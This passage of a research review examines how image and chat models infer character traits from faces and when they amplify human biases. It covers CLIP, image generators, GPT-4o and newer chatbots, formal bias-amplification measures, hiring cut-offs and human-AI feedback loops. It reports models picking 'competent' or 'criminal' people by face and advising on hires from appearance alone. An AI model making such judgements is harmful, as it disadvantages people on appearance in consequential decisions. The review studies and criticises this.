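| Outgoing | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Dominant | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The models learned visible attributes from relatively little data and gained little from the largest set. For trustworthiness, however, the models' rankings had, on average, almost nothing in common with people's until the training set reached 2.3 billion image-caption pairs. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that more data lets a model pick up subtler social biases. Neither network size nor training length made a detectable difference, which they take as a sign that the models had learned the bias from the captions rather than by processing faces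 more precisely.

Dominance and alertness were exceptions to the trend. The correlation with people's ratings stayed close to zero for dominance. For how alert a face looked, it became more negative as the training data grew, going from −0.14 to −0.29. Models trained on the same amount of data also differed a good deal. Among those trained on the largest set, the average correlation for trustworthiness was 0.36, but the best model reached 0.59.

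Wolfe and colleagues also found that the models learned an impression better when people agreed on it more. Across the 34 attributes, the correlation between raters' agreement and the models' similarity to people ranged from 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the model family. Their explanation is that captions repeat the associations a society shares, while one writer's personal taste has little effect among billions of examples.

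Noise in the ratings probably explains some of this pattern. When raters disagree, their average is noisy, which limits how strongly even a perfect model of the shared impression can correlate with it. For example, if only half of the variation in the averages would reappear with new raters, the highest correlation to expect is about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. The models may therefore have learned some of the less agreed-upon impressions better than their scores suggest.

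A model could rank faces as people do on each trait and still combine the traits differently. Wolfe and colleagues therefore compared how the attributes correlated with each other in the models and in people. The correlations were more like people's in models with larger training sets. The models and people showed similar broad clusters, such as one that grouped age, gender, sexuality and smugness, but differed in the details. People tended to find the same faces trustworthy and cute, while in the CLIP model the researchers examined most closely, "trustworthy" was associated with "smart" and "happy".

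CLIP is old for its field, but several later image generators use it to interpret written requests, and some chatbots use it to process pictures. Wolfe and colleagues asked three versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators, for portraits of people with each attribute and its opposite, then used a classifier based on human ratings to sort the portraits. For the newest version, SDXL-Turbo, the classifier scored 0.98 out of 1 on attractiveness, 0.65 on smartness and only 0.12 on trustworthiness. It scored higher on trustworthiness for the two older versions, at 0.51 and 0.64. So an image generator can learn very well what people find attractive without learning what they find trustworthy.

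### Chatbots that accept pictures

The companies behind the leading chatbots keep their training data and designs secret, but Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, consider open models a reasonable guide to how these chatbots work. In a typical design, one network turns the picture into numbers, and a language model processes these together with the words of the question and writes an answer. The answer can therefore draw on captions and on anything in the language model's training text about how honest or clever people look. Later in training, people compare answers, and the developer rewards the model for giving the kind those people prefer. This may make chatbots more flattering, and Grandas and colleagues suggest it as one influence on how chatbots rate faces.

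In *Comparing ChatGPT with human judgements of social traits from face photographs*, the psychologist Robin Kramer (2025) tested whether such training gives a chatbot human-like impressions. Kramer used pictures from a research database whose files are not openly available online, so ChatGPT had probably not seen them before. In the first test, ChatGPT had to choose between a face that people had rated high on attractiveness, dominance or trustworthiness and one they had rated low. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds*, reports that ChatGPT agreed with the human ratings on more than 85% of 360 pairs. It agreed most often on attractiveness and less often when the two faces had similar ratings.

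Pairs of extreme faces are easy to tell apart, so Kramer also had ChatGPT and 63 people rate the attractiveness of 40 White faces from 1 to 7. ChatGPT's ratings correlated at 0.52 with the average human ratings and at about 0.36 with those of individual raters. The ratings of unfamiliar faces that Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie collected imply a higher correlation, about 0.61, between two students judging attractiveness. The photographs and raters were different, but on this evidence ChatGPT was a fairly unusual judge of attractiveness, not a stand-in for the average person. It was also slightly less consistent than people when rating the same faces twice, with a correlation of 0.64 between its two sets of ratings, compared with 0.74 for the human raters.

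Kramer submitted the study in November 2024, and OpenAI has replaced the model several times since. Grandas and colleagues compared Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok with 2,513 human raters. The chatbots put 102 faces in much the same order of attractiveness as people did, with Grok agreeing least. The chatbots also gave higher ratings and used a narrower part of the scale. Grandas and colleagues all work for Qoves, a company that sells beauty advice.

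Kramer asked ChatGPT directly for its impressions of people in photographs and told it nothing else about them. Software that screens job applicants might also have a CV, or might never receive the photograph. In the human experiments on the attractiveness halo, relevant information about a person removed most of the effect. A chatbot with such information might likewise give a face little weight, but the face might also affect how it interprets the CV. Neither Kramer's tests nor the work on CLIP can settle this, because they compare a model's impressions with average human ratings and do not ask the model to make a decision.

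The same study looked for an attractiveness halo. Dolan reports that in 92.5% of comparisons, ChatGPT favoured the more attractive face on at least one of intelligence, sociability and confidence. This is weak evidence by itself, since three independent coin tosses would favour the attractive face at least once 87.5% of the time. Later work provides stronger evidence. *Generative AI Exhibits the Attractiveness Halo Effect* (Yonemitsu and Imano, 2026) found that AI consistently rated attractive faces higher for intelligence, trustworthiness and sociability. *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Gulati and colleagues in which models linked digitally beautified faces with more positive traits.

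Chatbots also form impressions of unfamiliar kinds of faces. In 13 experiments, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji found that OpenAI's GPT-4o reliably judged competence and trustworthiness from faces, including primate faces that had not appeared in its training data. This suggests that it had learned general cues rather than recalling what someone had written about a particular photograph.

It is harder to say which cues a chatbot uses. Grandas and colleagues tested whether a person's age, sex and ethnicity predicted attractiveness ratings, and only age predicted both people's and chatbots' ratings. People and chatbots may therefore arrive at similar rankings for different reasons. In *Perception or Prejudice*, Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,104 videos of people and found that a model could give the right personality score without basing it on the right evidence from the person's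 behaviour.

Kolli and colleagues looked for the cues directly. They generated 500 faces and made counterfactual versions that each changed one feature, such as glasses, a tattoo or a hairstyle. Six open models then chose one description from each of 25 opposite pairs, such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". For each image and pair, they asked 12 times, varying the wording order and random settings, and measured how much each edit changed the share of favourable answers.

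About 15 features accounted for nearly 80% of the total change. Clothing style had the largest effect, while skin blemishes and hair colour had almost none. The edits changed judgements of wealth and style most, and judgements of personality much less. The researchers had to use full-body pictures to show the clothes, but the originals showed only the head and shoulders, so some of the apparent effect of clothing may come from the wider view.

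## When does a model amplify a bias instead of copying it?

Most of the tests described so far measured how well a model's judgements of faces correlate with people's. A high correlation shows that the model and people agree on which faces look more trustworthy, but not which is more biased. If a model doubled the gap in ratings between every pair of faces, the correlation would stay the same. To find amplification, researchers have to compare the size of the gaps in the model's ratings with the size of the gaps in people's.

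Suppose that people who see two faces pick the more attractive one as more trustworthy 60% of the time. A model that also does so about 60% of the time mirrors their bias, while a model that does so 80% of the time amplifies it. A model reinforces the bias if its output makes the people who see it, or later training data, more biased. For example, people might start picking the attractive face 70% of the time after using the model.

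The definition of amplification also covers the effects of judgements, such as who gets an interview. A model that copies human judgements exactly can still make those effects more unequal.

### Measuring amplification

The standard measures come from image recognition. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to label the activity in a photograph and the sex of the person doing it. Women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training pictures, but 84% of the people the model labelled as cooking in new pictures. Across all activities, the skew toward one sex grew by an average of 5 percentage points.

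When there are two groups, Zhao and colleagues' measure links an activity or object to whichever group appears in more than half of its pictures. This goes wrong when one group is more common overall. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) gives the example of ovens in a collection with about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appeared in 56% of the oven pictures, so the measure linked ovens to men. But men made up about 71% of the people in the collection, so ovens were associated with women.

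Wang and Russakovsky's own measure corrects for this. When the question is how group membership affects a judgement, the formula is

BiasAmp = (1 / (|*A*| |*T*|)) Σₐ Σₜ [*y*ₐₜ Δₐₜ − (1 − *y*ₐₜ) Δₐₜ]

Δₐₜ = P(*T̂*ₜ | *a*) − P(*T*ₜ | *a*)

*y*ₐₜ = 1 if P(*a* and *T*ₜ) > P(*a*) × P(*T*ₜ), and 0 otherwise

Here *A* is the set of groups, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, and *T* is the set of labels, such as "trustworthy". |*A*| and |*T*| are the numbers of groups and labels, and the sums run over every combination of a group *a* and a label *t*. P(*T*ₜ | *a*) is the share of group *a* that has the label in the original data, and P(*T̂*ₜ | *a*) is the share that receives it from the model. Δₐₜ is the change from the first share to the second. *y*ₐₜ indicates whether the group and the label occurred together more often in the original data than they would by chance. An increase counts as amplification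 if they did, and a decrease counts as amplification if they did not.

One of Wang and Russakovsky's numerical examples can be applied to faces. Human raters and a model judge the same 120 faces.

| Group | Faces | Trustworthy according to people | Trustworthy according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 30 | 20 (67%) | 30 (100%) |
| Unsmiling | 90 | 30 (33%) | 0 (0%) |

People call smiling faces trustworthy more often than unsmiling ones, and the model calls every smiling face trustworthy and no unsmiling face. For smiling faces, *y* is 1 and Δ is +0.33. For unsmiling faces, *y* is 0 and Δ is −0.33, but the formula reverses the sign when *y* is 0, giving +0.33. The average is 0.33, so the model amplifies the bias. Zhao and colleagues' measure gives −0.6, which would mean a large reduction in bias, because 30 of the 50 faces that people called trustworthy were unsmiling and the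 measure counts that as a bias towards unsmiling faces.

The formula also separates two directions of influence that the older measure combines. Zhao and colleagues had found that their model strengthened a link between men and keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky analysed its predictions and found that it detected keyboards too rarely in pictures of men. The bias had grown because the model predicted "man" too often in pictures with keyboards. In judgements of character, the direction from a visible feature to a trait matters most.

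Neither measure works well if the labels in the training data are perfectly balanced between groups. A developer might, for example, collect equal numbers of men and women among the faces that raters called trustworthy, and do the same for those called untrustworthy. The model could still learn to favour one sex through something nobody labelled, such as a hairstyle. But the measures would have no imbalance in the original labels to compare with, and the changes for the two groups tend to cancel out.

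Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, propose directional predictability amplification to deal with this. They train a simple program to predict the original labels from group membership, and another to predict the model's labels from it. If Ψᴰ and Ψᴹ are the two programs' success rates, the measure is

DPA = (Ψᴹ − Ψᴰ) / (Ψᴹ + Ψᴰ)

The measure runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that group membership predicts the model's labels better than it predicts the original ones. The researchers first add random errors to the original labels until they are as inaccurate as the model's, so that ordinary mistakes don't distort the comparison. In tests on balanced picture collections, the measure detected biases that Wang and Russakovsky's formula scored as zero.

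Wang and Russakovsky's older formula can be a better choice than DPA. If 200 men and 100 women apply for a job and an employer hires 50 men and 25 women, both groups have a 25% chance of being hired. The older formula treats these data as unbiased, but DPA treats them as biased because the numbers of men and women differ. Tokas and colleagues recommend the older formula for hiring data. DPA also gives only one total for all groups and labels, which can hide a bias that grows for one trait and shrinks for another. Both measures were designed for fixed labels, although *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) extends directional measurement to image captions.

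The result also depends on the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky asked a language model to fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations. Its answers had an amplification score of 0.137 relative to an equal split between "he" and "she". Relative to American employment statistics, the same answers scored −0.125, which would count as a reduction. For facial trait inferences, the natural baseline is human judgment, so a score of zero means only that the model is as biased as people are.

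### When classifiers amplify

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) studied when models amplify bias in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They sorted pictures of clothes, animals and other things into two arbitrary classes, and created two groups by inverting the colours of some pictures. They controlled how strongly the groups and classes were linked by choosing how many pictures to invert in each class.

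The networks did not amplify bias when the groups and classes were unrelated. Amplification generally increased as the link became stronger, until the link was almost perfect and little further amplification was possible. The smallest and largest networks amplified more than those in between. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks rely on whatever is easiest to detect, while large ones have enough capacity to learn both the group and the class and use both. Networks trained on very small or very large datasets amplified less.

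The clearest pattern was that amplification depended on whether the group or the class was easier to see. When the networks had to recognise objects and inverted colours marked the group, they relied heavily on the obvious colour difference early in training, so amplification was strong. It then fell as the networks learned to recognise the objects. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the network had to detect inversion and the object defined the group, the early amplification turned into a reduction. In another test, they blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group, and amplification appeared only once the group picture was more visible.

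This suggests that models are likely to amplify biases in judgements of character, because it is much easier to see whether someone is smiling, attractive or male than whether raters would call that person trustworthy. But the experiments used two classes with correct labels, and no faces, so applying their results to judgements of character is an extrapolation. Amplification is also not inevitable in theory. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) covers both amplification and its opposite, and tests its predictions against experiments.

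A bias can also grow after training, when someone turns the model's scores into decisions, when many organisations use the same model, or when people learn from its answers. Detecting each of these requires a different comparison.

### Learning the majority's answer

If 60% of people say that face A looks more trustworthy than face B, a model trained to match a randomly chosen person's answer does best by always choosing A. It will then be right 60% of the time. If it chose A at random 60% of the time, it would be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore turns a 60:40 split in people's answers into a 100:0 split in the model's.

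Many models, including chatbots, learn probabilities instead. An ideal one would give A a probability of 60%, and the bias would then depend on how it chooses an answer. Drawing answers at random according to their probabilities keeps the 60:40 split, while always taking the most likely answer gives 100:0. Developers can also choose a split in between with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the computer squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, so A's share rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%.

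A model amplifies a bias only if it cannot predict how people's answers will differ. For example, people might judge 100 pairs of faces, all choosing the more attractive face in 60 pairs and the less attractive one in the other 40 because it is smiling. A model that detects the smiles can copy every answer and keep the 60:40 split. But if people split 60:40 in favor of the more attractive face on every pair, the model matches the most answers by choosing that face every time.

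Glickman and Sharot (2024) demonstrated this with faces in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They trained a neural network to classify the average expression of 12 faces as more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad, but each of several versions of the training labels had about 53% marked "sad". They then tested the network on new sets.

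| Training labels | "Sad" in the labels | "Sad" in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, except for 3% switched to "sad" | 53% | 53% |
| People's answers, 63% of them correct | 53% | 65% |
| Random, with a slight lean to "sad" | 53% | 100% |

The network amplified the bias more when the labels were noisier, even though the bias in the labels was the same each time. Trait impressions are also noisy, since people agree much less about trustworthiness than about age or masculinity. A model trained on individual people's choices may therefore amplify biases about character more than biases about visible features.

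To detect this, researchers need to know how often individual people choose each face. An average or a majority vote is not enough, because a panel that votes on every pair would also choose A every time. An employer who replaces a single recruiter with the model gets a stronger bias, but replacing a large panel may not change the bias.

### Selecting only the highest scores

An employer, or software acting for one, often ranks candidates and keeps those above a cut-off. This can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in who gets selected. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and one group averages 0.2 standard deviations higher. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group.

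| Share of all candidates selected | Selected from the higher-scoring group | Selected from the lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.85 |
| A tenth | 11.7% | 8.3% | 0.70 |
| A hundredth | 1.26% | 0.74% | 0.59 |

The scores are the same in every row. Changing only the cut-off moves the ratio from above to below 0.8, the level at which American regulators begin to suspect discrimination.

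A human recruiter whose ratings had the same gap would produce the same ratios, so a model should be compared with people who select the same share of the same candidates. A model can still worsen the ratios in two ways. It can score thousands of candidates cheaply, which encourages employers to collect more applications and select a smaller share. Its scores may also contain less random noise than a person's.

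Removing noise from ratings makes a bias more consistent. If half of the variance in one recruiter's ratings is noise, a model trained on the average of many recruiters can remove nearly all of it while keeping the two groups' average scores exactly as far apart. Measured in standard deviations, the gap then grows from 0.2 to 0.2 / √0.5, or about 0.28, because the scores vary less. The impact ratio for the top tenth falls from 0.70 to 0.61.

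Cut-offs can also account for amplification that appears to come from training. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, the model labelled 75.6% of people as men, although only 71.2% were. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off until the model predicted the right share of men, the measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. It is therefore worth testing other cut-offs before attributing amplification to training.

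### Sharing one model

Suppose a candidate applies to ten employers and competes each time with the same rival, whose face 60% of recruiters prefer. If each employer uses a different, independently chosen recruiter, the candidate has about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of losing all ten comparisons. If all ten employers use the same fixed model and it ranks the rival higher, the candidate loses all ten. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for this reliance on the same or similar algorithms.

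In this example, the model has learned the majority's answer, and all ten employers share it. Learning the majority's answer raises the candidate's average losses from six comparisons with independent recruiters to ten with the model. If all ten employers instead copied the decision of one randomly chosen recruiter, the candidate would still lose six comparisons on average, but would have a 60% chance of losing all ten. Sharing can therefore shut some people out completely without changing the average result.

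Human recruiters also share many impressions, so the contrast is smaller. If 90% of recruiters disfavour half of the candidates and 30% disfavour the other half, the average is still 60%, but about 17% of candidates are disfavoured ten times in a row even when recruiters judge independently. Employers who use different models may also keep some variety. Wang and Russakovsky found that equally accurate models can differ considerably in bias from one training run to the next. How much sharing matters in practice depends on how similar employers' models are, which only data on real hiring can show.

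To detect the problem, researchers would have to follow the same candidates across many employers and count how many were rejected by every one, because no single employer's records would show it.

### Learning from the model

To show that a model reinforces people's bias, researchers need to measure people's judgements before and after they use the model, and compare these with the judgements of people who did not use it. Glickman and Sharot did this with the network that had learned to classify faces as sad.

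The network's training labels came from 50 participants, each of whom had judged 100 sets of 12 faces shown for half a second. Another 50 participants then practised the task alone and called 49.9% of the sets sad. In the next 300 rounds, they answered, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 33% of the cases where the network disagreed. The share of sets they called sad before seeing the network's answer also rose, from 51% in the first block of rounds to 61% in the last.

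Participants did not become significantly more biased when they saw other people's answers instead of the network's. Those answers came from a third group of participants, who had seen the original answers and then called 55% of new sets sad, far fewer than the network did. When participants disagreed with this group's answers, they changed their own only 11% of the time.

The difference came partly from the network's stronger bias and partly from whose answers participants believed they were seeing. When the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, participants called 55% of the sets sad in the last block. Participants also called about 55% sad when the researchers presented people's answers as an AI's, although similar answers had produced no significant change when participants knew they came from people.

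In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot used pictures of "financial managers" made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead of the pictures, the rate went from 28% to 27%.

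These experiments support reinforcement, but they do not show a complete feedback loop. Nobody trained a new network on the answers of people influenced by the first one, so it is unclear whether the bias would have kept growing. Glickman and Sharot also say they do not know how long the effect lasts. Their participants judged emotions and occupations, not character.

In four experiments reported in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), 782 people chose words to describe strangers' character from their faces, first alone and then with advice they believed came from an AI. The researchers wrote or controlled the advice. Even without it, participants tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and stereotypically female traits for women. This tendency grew stronger when the advice followed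 the stereotypes and reversed when the advice contradicted them.

Stereotypical advice was more persuasive. In the second experiment, the gender gap in participants' choices was 46% as large as the gap in the advice when the advice was stereotypical, and 29% as large when it went against stereotypes. When GPT-3.5 turned the advice into short descriptions, the figures were 51% and 45%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. But the advice stayed on the screen while participants chose their words, so these results show that people followed it, not that they learned a lasting bias.

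There is some evidence that people keep such biases after they stop using the AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes the pair's earlier work, in which participants who had used a biased AI in a simulated medical task kept making its mistakes when they worked alone. In their new experiments, participants classified 60 tissue samples with an AI's help and then 25 without it. Telling them the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and biases also helped, but participants who received it still made more errors than people who never had the AI's help.

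Mixed groups of people and AI do not always become more extreme. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups revised stories together. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups balanced diversity and creativity better. Another experiment, on the spread of opinions, gave preliminary evidence that mixed groups ended up less polarised.

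Experiments on human-AI interaction also have a general reliability problem. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins complains that many experiments have too few participants and fewer than 10% of the papers he has read have open data. He does not single out Glickman and Sharot, who used pilot studies to choose their sample sizes and repeated the Stable Diffusion experiment with small changes. Allan and colleagues put their data online and replicated their main result with about twice as many people in each group.

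## Do current models judge faces more one-sidedly than people do?

When asked which of two faces looked more competent, four widely used models chose the face that human ratings favoured 88% to 96% of the time. An individual person would probably choose that face 60% to 75% of the time. The models' figures come from *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026), the most direct attempt so far to test whether chatbots amplify people's judgements of character from faces or only mirror them. The human figure is much less certain, because the researchers estimated it from ratings that people had given for another purpose.

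### Forced choices between faces

Lehr and colleagues ran 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials. In each trial, a model received two faces and had to pick one. Apart from some photographs of monkeys, the researchers used computer-generated faces that Todorov's group had altered in fixed steps to look more or less competent or trustworthy. Each pair contained two versions of the same base face, 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations (SD) apart on the features linked to the trait.

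Seven of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o. For competence, it judged 30 pairs of faces 20 times each. Half the questions asked for the more competent face and half for the more incompetent one, and the researchers varied which face came first. The table gives the share of trials in which GPT-4o made the choice that human ratings would predict, where guessing would give 50%.

| Question | All pairs | 6 SD apart | 4 SD apart | 2 SD apart |
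|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 87.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% | 70.0% |
| Trustworthiness | 72.7% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Traits related to competence, such as "smart" or "lazy" | 74.6% | 85.6% | 81.4% | 56.9% |
| Traits related to trustworthiness, such as "sincere" or "selfish" | 73.3% | 91.4% | 71.7% | 56.9% |
| Serious crimes | 68.7% | 91.1% | 62.2% | 52.8% |
| Consequential decisions | 75.2% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 48.3% |

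GPT-4o was less consistent when the faces were more alike, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the published faces and their ratings. If it had, it could have told similar faces apart as easily as different ones. When the researchers asked it where each face came from, it recognised the faces as computer-generated but never named their source. It made the predicted choice more often for favourable traits (about 80%) than for unfavourable ones (about 72%).

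In the crime questions, GPT-4o had to say which person was more likely to be a serial killer, be arrested for human trafficking, or defraud the public with a Ponzi scheme. It tended to choose the less trustworthy-looking face. In the consequential decisions, it advised on whom to hire as president of a large university, whose technology startup to invest in, and who should manage a retirement portfolio.

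The monkey experiment used photographs of ten rhesus macaques, five of which people had rated as nice and five as mean. GPT-4o chose the nicer-looking monkey as more trustworthy in 66% of 150 trials. All the trials reused the same ten pictures, so one or two distinctive monkeys could account for much of the result. This makes it weaker evidence of general learning than the number of trials suggests.

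The other six experiments repeated the competence questions and the consequential decisions with three newer "reasoning" models, which can work through intermediate steps before they answer.

| Model | Competence, all pairs | Competence, 2 SD apart | Decisions, all pairs | Decisions, 2 SD apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 70.0% | 75.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 84.0% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
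| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 78.5% | 89.4% | 69.5% |

All three newer models relied on faces more than GPT-4o did when advising on decisions, although a model that reasons might be expected to discount faces because research has found them to be a poor guide to character. The difference was greatest when the faces were most similar. In those cases, GPT-4o chose at about chance, while GPT-5 chose the more competent-looking person 91% of the time.

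These percentages measure how consistently a model prefers one face, not how strongly. A model with only a slight preference could still choose the same face every time. The prompts also told the models to rely on their instincts when uncertain, and gave them no other facts about the candidates. GPT-5's 97% therefore shows that it will choose a university president by face when it has no other information, but not how much the face would count if it also had a CV.

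Lehr and colleagues conclude that it is reckless to use language models to select people. Lehr works for Cangrade, which sells software for assessing job applicants and so has a commercial interest in how employers choose between such tools. The researchers have published their data and transcripts.

### How often would people choose the same face?

The human ratings of competence came from Oh, Buck and Todorov's *Revealing Hidden Gender Biases in Competence Impressions of Faces* (2019), the study that introduced the faces. Its participants had rated faces one at a time on a nine-point scale. Lehr and colleagues used a method based on L. L. Thurstone's law of comparative judgement (1927) to estimate how often those participants would have picked the more competent-looking face from a pair.

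Thurstone assumed that a face does not make exactly the same impression every time. Impressions vary around an average, and someone who compares two faces picks the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment. In the simplest version, the impressions of both faces are normally distributed, vary equally and are independent of each other. The probability of picking face A over face B is then

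P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / (σ√2))

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average ratings of the two faces, σ is the standard deviation of a single face's ratings, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by 0.46σ, it is about 63%.

Lehr and colleagues' estimate for people was 62.65%, compared with 87.8% for GPT-4o. Between the most similar pairs and the most different ones, the figure rose only from 60.4% to 64.0% for people, but from 70% to 98% for GPT-4o.

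The estimate is probably somewhat too low. Some raters score all faces higher or lower than other raters do. This doesn't affect which of two faces a person chooses, but it increases σ, which moves the estimate towards 50%. Hehman and colleagues found that such differences between raters account for 22.8% of the variance in ratings on average. If they account for the same share here, removing them raises the estimate to only about 64%.

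A larger error could come from treating a person's impressions of the two faces as independent. Both faces are versions of the same base face, so someone who responds well to one will often respond well to the other. If the two impressions have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))))

With the same difference in average ratings, a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 gives about 68%. When Kramer's participants rated the attractiveness of identical photographs twice, their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74. That is only a rough guide to ρ here, but a ρ of 0.74 would give about 74%. To match GPT-4o's 88%, ρ would have to be about 0.92.

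On these assumptions, GPT-4o still makes the predicted choice more often than an individual person would, but the gap may be much smaller than 25 percentage points. Seeing both faces side by side could also make small differences easier for people to notice, which would narrow the gap further. Giving people the same pairs and instructions as GPT-4o would be the most reliable way to measure the gap.

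The human sample may also have been small. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Gender Bias Sways How We Perceive Competence in Faces*, one of the original rating experiments had 33 participants, only some of whom rated competence. Another problem is that chatbots may pick the "competent" face based on how masculine it looks. In the first version of Oh and colleagues' face model, more competent-looking faces were also more attractive. A second version removed that difference, but its competent-looking faces still looked more confident and masculine.

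### One model against many people

The difference between GPT-4o and people looks much larger in a second comparison by Lehr and colleagues. They asked GPT-4o to rate versions of three of the base faces on the same nine-point scale, 50 times per face. How far a face had been altered explained 81% of the variance in GPT-4o's ratings but only 3.6% in people's.

This compares one model's repeated answers with the answers of many different people, and differences between those people lower the percentage of variance explained. In Hehman and colleagues' data, all the differences between faces together explained only 13% of the variance in ratings of a group of traits that included competence. That study used other faces and raters, but its result suggests that the percentage for people could never have come near 81%.

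The two percentages could differ this much even if people and the model were equally biased. Suppose the alterations shift the average rating equally for both, producing a standard deviation of 0.4 points on their own. If people's ratings also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the alterations explain 0.4² / (0.4² + 2.1²), or 3.5%, of the variance. If the model's ratings vary by only 0.2 points for other reasons, the alterations explain 80%. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-4o is more consistent than a crowd, but is not good evidence that its bias is stronger. Comparing how many points the average rating rises with each step of alteration would be more informative.

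A panel of people could also match GPT-4o's forced-choice result. If each person independently has a 62.65% chance of picking the predicted face in every pair, a majority vote of 21 people will pick it about 88% of the time, the same rate as GPT-4o.

Grandas and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared chatbots with people on attractiveness. Two people's rankings correlated at 0.35 on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT correlated at 0.43 to 0.46 with individual people, and at about 0.75 with the average of everyone's ratings. A typical person correlated at only 0.59 with the average of the other people. Grok didn't fit the pattern, correlating at 0.33 with individuals and 0.58 with the average.

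The four chatbots also agreed with each other much more than people did, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.86. This is partly because the researchers averaged each chatbot's ratings over at least six runs, which removed most of the noise. Even so, the agreement suggests that employers who choose different chatbots may get similar judgements of the same faces.

### Explanations for the gap

Lehr and colleagues caution that neither of their comparisons exactly repeats a human experiment, and they call the figures demonstrations. They suggest three reasons why GPT-4o might look more biased than people.

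One explanation for the gap between models and people is that AI models generally exaggerate human characteristics, including biases. This fits other research but does not explain how the exaggeration happens. A model that had learned to give the majority's answer would produce much the same results here. Lehr and colleagues leave open how much of the gap comes from stronger bias and how much from more uniform answers.

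Another possibility is that GPT-4o applies the cues more mechanically than people do. People often rated the faces with the most "competent" features as less competent than more moderate ones, whereas GPT-4o consistently rated them highest. This would help explain why the human estimate hardly rises as the faces move further apart. The newer models were sometimes less mechanical. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, made the predicted competence choice in 96.0% of trials with faces 4 SD apart, but in 92.5% with faces 6 SD apart. Lehr and colleagues suggest that models learn a simple version of a human judgement first and add its subtleties later.

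Finally, people may hide their biases to impress researchers. The study would then underestimate human bias, and the model might match what people really think. This is plausible for questions about crime, which many people would be reluctant to answer. It is less convincing for competence, since participants had little reason to be polite about computer-generated faces.

### Attractiveness

Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty and the Bias*, tested seven open models, all small by current standards. They used photographs of 462 people, each with and without a beauty filter from a popular selfie app. Human raters had found 96.1% of the faces more attractive with the filter and none less attractive. For each picture, the models answered questions in 91 scenarios covering jobs, traits and conditions. They had to choose between two answers, such as "confident" and "insecure", with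 no neutral option. The researchers varied the order of the answers and ran every scenario with three random settings.

On average, the filter made a statistically significant difference to a model's answers in 86.2% of the scenarios. An attractiveness halo appeared in 94.8% of the scenarios where one was possible. This evidence is much broader than a test of two or three traits, and it comes from changing the same person's picture. But a filter might also make someone look younger or healthier, so attractiveness may not be the only thing that changed.

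Both percentages count scenarios and do not measure how large the effects were. A model that switched from "insecure" to "confident" for a few per cent of the people could count the same as one that switched for half of them. The collection includes ratings of each picture by at least 25 people, on traits such as intelligence and trustworthiness. But the raters used a seven-point scale while the models chose between two words, so comparing them would raise the same difficulties as the competence estimate.

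Grandas and colleagues avoided this problem by having people and chatbots use the same seven-point scale, and on one measure the chatbots were less one-sided. After adjusting for age and ethnicity, people rated men's faces 0.65 points lower than women's, while the chatbots' gap was about 0.1 to 0.2 points. But the chatbots also used a narrower part of the scale, which matters when ranking people by score. GPT's gap of 0.22 points is about 0.33 standard deviations of its ratings, while the human gap is about 0.41 standard deviations of people's individual ratings, so by this measure GPT's bias is only slightly smaller than people's.

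### When do models refuse to answer?

Chatbots sometimes refuse to judge people from their faces, and researchers often have to work around this. Before asking GPT-4o about crimes, Lehr and colleagues tested a larger set of questions and dropped those it would not answer, so their 68.7% covers only questions it accepted. Gulati and colleagues left out GPT-4, partly because its safeguards often blocked questions about a single face and partly because the owners of the photographs had forbidden their use with models that run on a company's servers.

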